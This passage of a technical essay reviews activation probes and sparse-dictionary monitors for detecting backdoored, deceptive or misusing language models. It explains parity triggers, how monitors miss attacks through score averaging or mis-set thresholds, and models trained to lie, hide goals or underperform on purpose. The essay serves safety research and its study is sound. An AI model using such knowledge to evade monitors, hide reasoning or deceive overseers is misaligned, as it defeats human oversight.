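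log [P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) · n

The right side is a linear probe on n that needs no training data, because its direction is the difference between two vectors in the model's weights. If the model outputs A when some parity is odd and B when it is even, this probe recovers the parity perfectly, no matter how the earlier layers computed it.

The trace is also strong if the behaviour is reliable. To favour A over B 99 to 1 on odd inputs and B over A 99 to 1 on even ones, the readout has to be 4.6 on odd inputs and −4.6 on even ones. A single layer might classify a vast number of parities with margins too thin to use, but a parity that controls the output needs a usable margin. If the parity only raises the probability of A from 50% to 52%, the readout moves by just 0.08, but the effect on behaviour is just as small.

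### Linear interfaces between layers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, extend this argument to connections inside the model. They assume that every layer adds its output to the residual stream and that the same weights apply at every position. They also assume that the unembedding is linear and that attention heads copy information between positions linearly. Their theorem covers "communicable" features, which occur in more than one context and which a linear interface can recover. They prove that the part of the activation relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. "France" would therefore use the same subspace whether a text names the country or calls it "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

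The proof is that if w · h recovers the feature, any difference between two contexts with the same feature value is perpendicular to w. But the definition already assumes that a linear readout recovers the feature, so the theorem doesn't show that every property a model uses is communicable. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to what it reads, so it can act on five separate bits that no earlier layer has combined.

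A linear interface can also pass on a nonlinear code without decoding it. An attention head's copying step would preserve the number x₁ + 0.4x₂, which stored two symbols in the onion example, and a linear probe at the new position still couldn't read the second symbol.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, compared with 1% for guessing. In some other runs the model arranged its numbers in circles, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs.

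This result supports the last-layer argument, because it suggests that the linear unembedding, not the task, guarantees readability. It also shows why the argument may not apply to activations in middle layers, where the remaining layers together form a nonlinear output network that could use an answer a linear probe misses.

Saurez and colleagues also looked for shared directions in four language models. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the activation for a class name, such as the name of a country, with the average activation for descriptions of each class. The name was closest to its own class's average in 86–98% of attention heads, depending on whether the classes were countries, animals, cartoon characters or emotions. This is good evidence of shared directions for properties that have a name in the vocabulary, but it doesn't cover unnamed properties such as the parity of five unrelated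 properties.

### What the last layer leaves open

The guarantee covers only the last layer, at the token where the model makes its choice. A monitor halfway through the model may detect nothing. A monitor at the last layer can still block the token, but it provides little information beyond the model's token probabilities.

The trace also doesn't show which computation produced it. The direction u_A − u_B shows which token the model favours, and many ordinary factors push the activation along it. A layer can add the parity directly to this direction without giving the parity a direction of its own. An auditor would then see that the model favours A, but not that a parity is the reason.

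A behaviour may also take more than two tokens to describe. Suppose a model agrees to a request by starting with "Sure" or "Here", and refuses by starting with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". Give the four tokens these unembedding vectors in two dimensions:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | (1, 1) | agrees |
| Here | (−1, −1) | agrees |
| Sorry | (1, −1) | refuses |
| Unfortunately | (−1, 1) | refuses |

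If the final activation is one of these four vectors, the matching token gets the highest score. A linear probe can tell any two of the tokens apart, but "agrees or refuses" is the XOR of the two coordinates, so no linear probe on them can read it. The model has not computed the XOR either, which arises only when someone groups the four words by meaning. In this case, a monitor can easily solve the problem by adding the probabilities of "Sure" and "Here".

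Detection is harder when the relevant tokens are far apart. Suppose one line of a program records a length in metres or feet, and a later line treats it as metres or feet. The result is wrong exactly when the two units differ. Each choice of unit is linearly readable at its own token, and neither is suspicious alone. A monitor that scores one token at a time can detect the error only if the model has represented the mismatch somewhere.

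Finally, evaluators have nothing to read if the trigger never occurs in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many tests they need to encounter it. If the trigger appears in a share ε of tests, m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to encounter it with probability at least 1 − η.

Parity is a poor way to make a trigger rare. If five independent properties each occur in 10% of texts, an odd number of them occurs in 34% of texts, so eight tests have a 96% chance of including at least one such text. A parity trigger would therefore fire often in testing, though it would look erratic. All five properties occur together in only one text in 100,000, so a trigger that requires all five might never fire in testing. A 95% chance of seeing it fire would take about 300,000 tests. But that trigger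 is a simple AND, which a linear probe can compute from the separate bits.

### Five properties and three auditors

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends brand A instead of brand B when an odd number of these five properties hold: the request is in French, contains a number, mentions a city, ends with a question mark, and comes from a returning customer. Each property holds in half of the requests, independently of the others. The model has 40 layers, stores the properties linearly from early on, and computes their parity in the MLP of layer 20. An auditor who suspects that some combination matters has 1,000 candidate properties, which form 8.25 trillion possible groups of five.

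One auditor has labelled examples, each containing a request, the brand that the model recommended and the activations at every layer. Before layer 20, a linear probe predicts the brand with 50% accuracy. From layer 20 onwards it may be able to predict the brand, and at the last layer it certainly can. The jump in accuracy between two neighbouring layers would be a clue that the model had combined several properties there.

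This auditor has to learn the parity to find out *which* properties matter. Training a nonlinear probe on the early layers by gradient descent is subject to the statistical query bound, which requires about 825 million queries at a tolerance of 0.01. But the auditor can instead read the 1,000 properties with linear probes and solve for the right set directly.

| Method | What it requires | Cost |
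|---|---|---|
| Learning from averages | labelled examples | about 825 million queries |
| Gaussian elimination | labels with no exceptions | about 1,010 examples |
| Trying every group of five | labels with some exceptions | 8.25 trillion groups |
| Switching one property at a time | the ability to run the model | 1,001 runs |

Checking every group of five properties against 512 examples takes roughly 200 trillion simple operations, or about half an hour at 100 billion operations per second. With ten hidden properties instead of five, the search would take around two million years. If even one of the five properties is missing from the list, Gaussian elimination and the search through groups both fail, because the other four alone carry no information about the brand. Switching one property at a time would still find those four.

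Another auditor has only activations from ordinary requests and doesn't know that the brand matters. Suppose a second model lacks the trigger and differs from the first only from the MLP of layer 20 onwards. The two models' activations before that MLP are the same, so no analysis of them could reveal the trigger, even with unlimited computing power. This differs from the difficulty of learning parity because the information is absent from those activations.

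After layer 20, the parity may have its own direction, active on half of all requests. A sparse dictionary could learn a latent for it, although the sparsity penalty discourages latents that fire so often. The auditor could treat the latent's firing as a label and search for the properties that determine it, but that is again the problem of learning a parity. The auditor would also have little reason to examine this latent among tens of thousands.

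The auditor with the weights can run the model on any request and edit its activations partway through. Starting from any request, this auditor can switch each of the 1,000 properties in the layer-19 activation in turn and measure (u_A − u_B) · n at the end. Exactly five of these switches reverse the recommendation.

The same test usually fails for an AND. If brand A requires all five properties and each occurs in 10% of requests, only about one request in 2,200 has at least four of them. In any other request, changing a single property doesn't change the recommendation. Parity, which is among the hardest functions to learn from averages, is among the easiest to find by changing one input at a time.

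The weights can also show the circuit directly, at least in a simple case. In the hand-built parity circuit, five hidden units all take the same sum as input, so their incoming weights have components along five of the 1,000 directions and are perpendicular to the rest. A trained layer would be much messier, with thousands of neurons and many overlapping computations.

An auditor who has the weights therefore doesn't need to learn the parity from examples, but still has to know which output to watch. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has five billion pairs, and many harmful behaviours are not a choice between two tokens. The auditor also needs a list of candidate properties, although a missing property does less harm here, because the auditor can still use the switches to find the relevant properties that are on the list.

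### What cryptographic hardness covers

Cryptographic results, including a theorem by Srivastava, prove under standard assumptions that a model can have unsafe behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs would detect.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that the same hardness defeats activation probes. Suppose a trigger looks random to anyone without a secret key, so that no efficient algorithm can predict it from the input without that key. Activations can be computed efficiently from the input, so if a probe could predict the trigger from them, computing the activations and applying the probe would be such an algorithm.

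Computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the secret. The cryptographic assumption applies only to people who don't have that secret. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations can contain the result.

The last-layer argument gives a counterexample to Haralambiev's corollary. If the trigger decides between tokens A and B, the probe u_A − u_B detects the trigger almost perfectly. The corollary would limit this probe to about 50% accuracy, since every transformer's activations are efficiently computable. The corollary's limit does hold for activations that the secret has not affected, such as those from layers before the model evaluates the trigger.

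An auditor with the weights may still be unable to extract the secret. Haralambiev cites a result by Christiano and colleagues that inspecting a deliberately obfuscated model without running it can be infeasible. Finding an input that sets off the trigger can also be hard. A monitor has an easier task than an auditor looking for the trigger in advance, because it only has to recognise the behaviour when the trigger fires.

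Srivastava's analysis also has a more favourable result for evaluators who look inside the model. It gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the risk in deployment:

m = 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²ε²)

Here ε is the allowed error in the estimate and η is the chance of exceeding it. The probe's quality, γ, is its accuracy on triggered inputs plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. With γ = 0.8 and both ε and η at 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 samples. A probe that only guesses has γ = 0, for which the formula gives no finite number. The result therefore assumes a probe that does better than guessing, which a linear probe on a balanced parity does not do until the model has computed the parity.

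### How much reasoning models leave unwritten

Most language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors can read it. Activation monitoring matters more if models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete. It makes the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably isn't benefiting from step-by-step written reasoning about it. Any reasoning about the topic then has to happen within forward passes, each a single trip through the model's layers to produce a token.

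A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. Writing a token removes this limit, because the model reads the token back in at the first layer and can build on it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview benefits slightly from meaningless filler text such as "1 2 3", which gives it extra forward passes. But the filler doesn't carry results forward, so the extra computation must be almost entirely parallel. When Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model performed no worse, which suggests that the wording did not contain a hidden code.

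Anthropic concludes that the model should be much worse at covert work than at overt work when the task benefits from sequential reasoning. It adds that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may need little such reasoning. Computing the parity of five properties needs hardly any. One MLP layer can do it, so a model would never have to write the computation down.

Five months later, the next generation of models could do far more in a forward pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its written reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this on competition maths problems, based on how long they take people to solve. Without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes,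 compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

A similar independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes across 37 benchmarks. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which leaves few hard questions to measure it by. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The earlier study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had found that ability without written reasoning grew about half as fast as the ability to do software tasks with it. It attributed most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

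OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. It gave the model secret maths problems during a programming task, each of which normally takes Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected this. However, Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and some of its successful attacks on a planted target included no written reasoning. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

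The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and also made it reveal less of its thinking. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says it did not intend Astra to write out less reasoning. If developers build models that pass information through their layers several times before each token, the limit on sequential steps would be higher. The last-layer argument would still hold as long as a linear unembedding chose the token.

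These measurements show how much a model can compute without writing, but they don't measure how much it can hide from a probe. A model that solves a 30-minute problem in one forward pass may store every intermediate result along a readable direction. In at least one case, unwritten content was readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) translated Claude's activations into text during a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail. In some runs where Claude refused and never mentioned being tested, the translations still described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

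## What feature-based monitors have caught and missed

Google DeepMind runs activation probes on prompts that users send to Gemini, and Anthropic has tested a similar system on live Claude traffic. Researchers have also built probes for lies, sabotage and hidden goals. These monitors catch a lot while using very little compute, but many of them fail on inputs unlike their training data. If a monitor misses a property that any linear probe can detect in the same activations, the failure did not happen because the property was encoded only nonlinearly.

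### From activation to alarm

A monitor first scores each token. For a linear probe, the score is w · h + b. For an SAE, it is the strength of one latent or a weighted sum of several. The monitor then combines the token scores into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The developer might have the alarm block the reply or send the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier.

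*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* plots a monitor's scores for 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request unfolds, and triggers an alert when it first exceeds the threshold. If the model then refuses, the score should drop so that the refusal can go through.

The way a monitor combines token scores matters as much as the probe. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 8 each and every other token scores −1. In a 15-token prompt, the average is 5. In a 1,000-token prompt it is −0.91, so a monitor that averages the scores and flags anything above zero misses the attack. Using the highest score would catch it but cause more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain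 to cause one. As a compromise, many monitors average the scores over short windows of tokens and use the highest average.

Developers usually set the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate they can accept on harmless text. Reflection AI allowed its cyber misuse monitor to raise alarms on up to 5% of harmless agent sessions, whereas Anthropic allowed its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Google DeepMind instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

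A monitor needs a low false-alarm rate because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 96% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would raise 96 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

### Probes on production traffic

Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes had an overall weighted error of about 2.5%, compared with 2.0% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was used to classify the prompts. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using a probe for the clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

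The weighted figure mostly reflects ordinary traffic. The probe and Gemini each missed 9% of short attacks, but the probe missed more of the attacks spread over several turns (26%, compared with 14% for Gemini) and more of those that another model had disguised (42%, compared with 21%).

Anthropic's system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer and screens every exchange. If its score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

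0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For a month, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The system used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers.

The evidence on how many harmful exchanges got through comes from paid testers, since the refusal rate does not measure this. The testers made about 198,000 attempts to get around the system and found one serious weakness. On a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

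Reflection AI's monitor, a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters, caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions. A text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. When Reflection AI replayed a set of attacks on its model, the monitor reduced their estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This estimate counts an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the response. These figures probably cover the clearer cases, because the labelling process excluded any passage on which its judgements disagreed.

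### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, because the label depends on what the model believes. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research found a simple way around this, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and gave it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They then trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They cut the last five tokens from each reply so that the probe would learn the model's intention rather than whether the statement was true.

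The probe also detected quite different kinds of deception, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests, with AUROCs above 0.96. Its reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That detection rate depended on an error in setting the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code took the 99th percentile of all token scores, although the monitor judges a whole reply by its average score. The 99th percentile of token scores can differ a lot from that of reply averages. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 1. Only ten of the 19,610 tokens score 1, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0, but a threshold just above 0 flags two of the 100 replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from reply averages, detection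 on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

A much larger training set has since produced stronger probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something the model was told or would know. They trained four kinds of probe on these transcripts, then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task, such as programming, and sometimes a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

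On one agent, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, the best probes beat the best text monitors slightly on AUROC:

| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a Kimi K3 text monitor. However, the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a deployed monitor might not match these rates.

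The comparison also favours the probe because the text monitors did not see the agent's reasoning or instructions, while the agent's activations could still reflect an instruction to pursue the side task. This advantage cannot explain the whole result, because steps taken before the agent began the side task counted as innocent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested cases that no monitor could solve from the text alone. They asked models that had learned a hidden goal in training whether they had that goal, and also asked them about goals they did not have. The same denial, word for word, could be a lie from one model and true from another. The probes separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five of the eight models.

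The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which subtracts the log-probability of a reply denying the lie from that of a reply admitting it. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their most elaborate probes. By the last-layer argument, the difference between two token scores is a linear readout, so for most of these models the last layer held a linear signal of the lie even while the model was denying it.

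### Unfamiliar data

The clearest failures come from monitors that work on one kind of data but not another. In Google DeepMind's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A nonlinear version with an MLP and attention still missed 88%.

Training the nonlinear version of the probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Keeping the linear probe but replacing the overall average with the peak of a running average reduced its misses to 1.7%, although false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. The harmful request was therefore already linearly readable, but averaging over the whole prompt had obscured it.

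Natarajan and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill's probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and on one dataset of answers under pressure it scored 0.374. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training the probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697. The researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results, so a developer who didn't know what kind of lie to expect would probably do worse.

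They also trained linear probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that success may come from quirks of each dataset, but a linear probe can clearly separate the examples within a dataset using the activations, and the difficulty is finding a single direction that works across all the datasets.

A competition in July 2026 produced similar failures. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group whose team led for most of the month, reports that the competition's three baseline probes scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on the harder of two datasets. The baseline text monitor did little better, at 0.53 to 0.61. All five linear probes the team examined gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

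The XOR directions that Samuel Marks found could produce such reversals if a probe learned the XOR of lying and a property that never varied in its training data. The probe would then fail because a joint computation is linearly readable, not because it is hidden. None of these studies tested this explanation.

EleutherAI's final detector relied mainly on a small language model to check the facts in a reply. Fact-checking alone scored 0.926 on average, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score to 0.945. Most of that information came from the probabilities that the suspect model would answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its reply was honest. The team used an activation probe only when the transcript included tool use and had no factual claims to check.

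Fine-tuning an entire language model as a lie detector can also fail on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. These detectors could compute nonlinear functions at every layer, so they probably didn't fail for lack of nonlinearity.

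### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether probes that catch models instructed to lie also catch models trained to lie. They trained 13 models with a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

The researchers tested Goldowsky-Dill's method and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that pass. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

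| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means the scores still contained useful information. Goldowsky-Dill's method did no better than guessing partly because its threshold, which was set on ordinary replies, was wrong for these models.

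The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed a model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to lie, Goldowsky-Dill's method still scored only 0.5, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training the model to lie had made this probe less effective.

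Hollinsworth and colleagues ran hidden-goal tests on eight models, seven of which came from this study. Their probes did considerably better than the earlier ones, which is evidence that the earlier probes missed some of the information in the activations. The later probes had more varied training data and could read several tokens and layers together, so it is unclear which change helped more. On agent sabotage, their probes were still improving when the training data ran out at about 153,000 examples.

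One result from the study might involve a truly nonlinear computation. With Kimi K3 as the agent, an average of linear probes scored 0.89 on sabotage, while an average of MLP probes reading the same tokens scored 0.94. Two probes that combined information across tokens and layers scored 0.98. The models may have stored some relevant facts separately, leaving the probe to combine them. But the study included no linear probe that reads the same range of tokens and layers as the best two, so their higher scores might have a simpler cause. On the other large models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of one another.

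### Labels that mean something else

A probe can also fit its training labels and still detect the wrong thing. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors of deliberate underperformance that read text embeddings rather than a model's activations. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

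Sometimes it isn't clear that the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier models trained to deceive held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model might have learned only to give a certain answer to a certain question. Even Llama 3.3 70B without such training confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels, about a quarter of the labels changed.

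Hollinsworth and colleagues saw the same difficulty in a model they trained to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users, at the same false-alarm rate of 2%. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe would be right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who asked only as a free user would still miss the goal.

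The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on another model, which had been trained to fail maths questions on purpose and denied doing so. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This again suggests that the low score arose because the model did not believe it was failing on purpose, rather than because the probe was weak.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a monitor would miss strategic deception in practice.

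### Sparse dictionaries as monitors

SAEs have had more success in investigations than in routine classification. In an auditing game that Anthropic reported in 2025, four teams examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would be rated highly by reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Cooney and colleagues consider this one of the best-verified examples of a hidden goal, because the behaviour extended to reward-model biases that training had not directly rewarded.

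Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. SAE latents helped the investigators form hypotheses, but the game does not show how much the latents contributed beyond the other methods.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE latents generalised less well to new kinds of harmful prompt than linear probes on the same activations. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Because the linear probes worked, the model's representation of harmfulness cannot be purely nonlinear, and the improvement from chat data suggests that the original dictionaries lacked some relevant latents. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

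Other tasks have given similar results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did not consistently outperform other probes. This is unsurprising, since a latent in a plain SAE is little more than a linear probe. A dictionary can supply a useful direction that a probe would otherwise have to find, but it also discards part of the activation and may lack rarer features.

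A latent's name can mislead too. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues, who found that many latents that seemed to represent reasoning responded to words that often appear in reasoning, not to the reasoning itself.

### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE to compare the features a truth probe reads with those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", then ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. The first used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely the direction of latent i matches the probe's. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the latent would affect the answer.

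Only two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. That is far more than chance would give, but it means that most of what the probe weighted heavily was not what the answer depended on most. The researchers then removed groups of latents from the activation and counted how many answers changed:

| Latents removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 that ranked high for both probe and model | 13% |
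| 54 that ranked high for both | 27% |
| 16 that ranked high for the probe only | 6% |
| 16 chosen at random | 1% |

The order is partly a result of how the researchers chose the shared latents, which they selected for their expected effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements they had not used for the rankings. Still, removing the probe-specific latents changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did. The probe's score can therefore change without a corresponding change in the model's behaviour.

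A monitor can detect lying by reading a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as that direction stays correlated with lying. But the monitor could fail in a new setting where the correlation breaks, even if the model computes its answer in the same way as before.

### Likely causes of the failures

The table lists 12 failures or limitations, each with the cause that the evidence best supports. A "misleading label" is one that tracks something other than the property of interest.

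| What happened | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Gemini probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts | Shifted data | The same linear probe caught most of them when it stopped averaging over the whole prompt |
| A deception probe scored 0.374 on answers under pressure | Shifted data | Better-matched training instructions raised the score to 0.697 |
| Probes did poorly on models trained to lie | Shifted data | Later probes with more varied data did much better |
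| Five linear probes reversed on new datasets | Shifted data | They worked fairly well in familiar settings |
| Fine-tuned detectors fell from 0.95 to 0.70–0.75 | Shifted data, with some doubtful labels | They failed only on new kinds of lie |
| A detector's recall fell from 89% to 2% | Misleading label | It had learned which model wrote the text |
| A probe scored 0.63 on denials of deliberate failure in maths | Misleading label | It scored 0.93 after the model saw an example of its behaviour |
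| Nobody can measure how often probes miss strategic deception | No labelled examples | Researchers cannot confirm what a model believes |
| SAE classifiers trailed linear probes on harmful prompts | Missing latent | Training the SAEs on chat data helped |
| SAE classifiers gave no consistent gain over other probes | Missing or imprecise latent | Other probes did as well from the same activations |
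| A truth probe relied on latents with little effect on answers | Readable but unused direction | Removing them changed few answers |
| Linear probes trailed by up to 0.09 on Kimi K3 | Unclear, possibly a nonlinear computation | MLP probes did better on the same tokens, but the best probes also read more tokens and layers |

None of the 12 cases has been shown to involve a truly nonlinear computation, and only the Kimi K3 result is a plausible candidate. Shifted data is the most common cause, with five cases.

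Like most probing studies, these benchmarks test properties that researchers can name and label, such as lying or asking for malware. They are unlikely to include a behaviour that depends on a parity, so this count does not estimate how often each problem occurs in deployed models.

### How far to rely on them

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. In the personal essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda includes both interpretability and methods that read a model's text in this doubt. An auditor might find evidence of deception, but it is very hard to prove that there is no deception. Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence, because it may catch things the others miss.

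How much a second monitor helps depends on how independent its errors are from the first monitor's. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing. In tests on attacks against Claude, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced the number of successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers did. But the probe and the text classifier had learned from the same kind of data, so an unfamiliar attack might get past both.

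Anthropic takes a similar position on its newer tools. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that methods for translating a model's activations into text are now the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses of lie detectors. An auditor could use one to decide which conversations or models to investigate, and even a moderately accurate detector would help with that. A developer might want to use one to support a claim such as that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a dangerous goal. They conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims.

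Hollinsworth and colleagues are more confident about everyday monitoring. They recommend that developers use activation probes on every deployment of a potentially risky model, because the probes match or beat text monitors and cost far less to run. But they warn that false alarms may still be a problem in practice, and that a probe may miss a harmful persona that is inactive during the audit.

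## Ways of reading a model that do not assume sparse linear features

A linear probe can only add up what the model has stored, so it misses a parity until the model has computed it. A probe that multiplies stored properties together might detect the parity earlier. Other methods analyze the weights or the neurons, which must contain the circuit for a parity even if the activations before it contain no trace of the answer. The shopping assistant that recommends brand A when an odd number of five properties hold is a useful test case because we know exactly what these methods would have to find.

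### Probes that multiply

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor for harmful prompts that extends the linear probe with products. Its input is z, the average of a prompt's activations over all tokens at one layer, and its output is a score:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each degree k, the probe takes 64 inner products with z, raises each to the power k and adds up the results. For an activation with 4,096 entries, giving every product of five entries its own weight would take about 10¹⁸ weights, while the fifth-degree term in this form needs about 260,000.

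The researchers trained the probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 prompts, many of them written to get around safeguards. The table gives F1 scores on separate test prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Linear probe | Pairs only | MLP probe | Polynomial, degree 5 |
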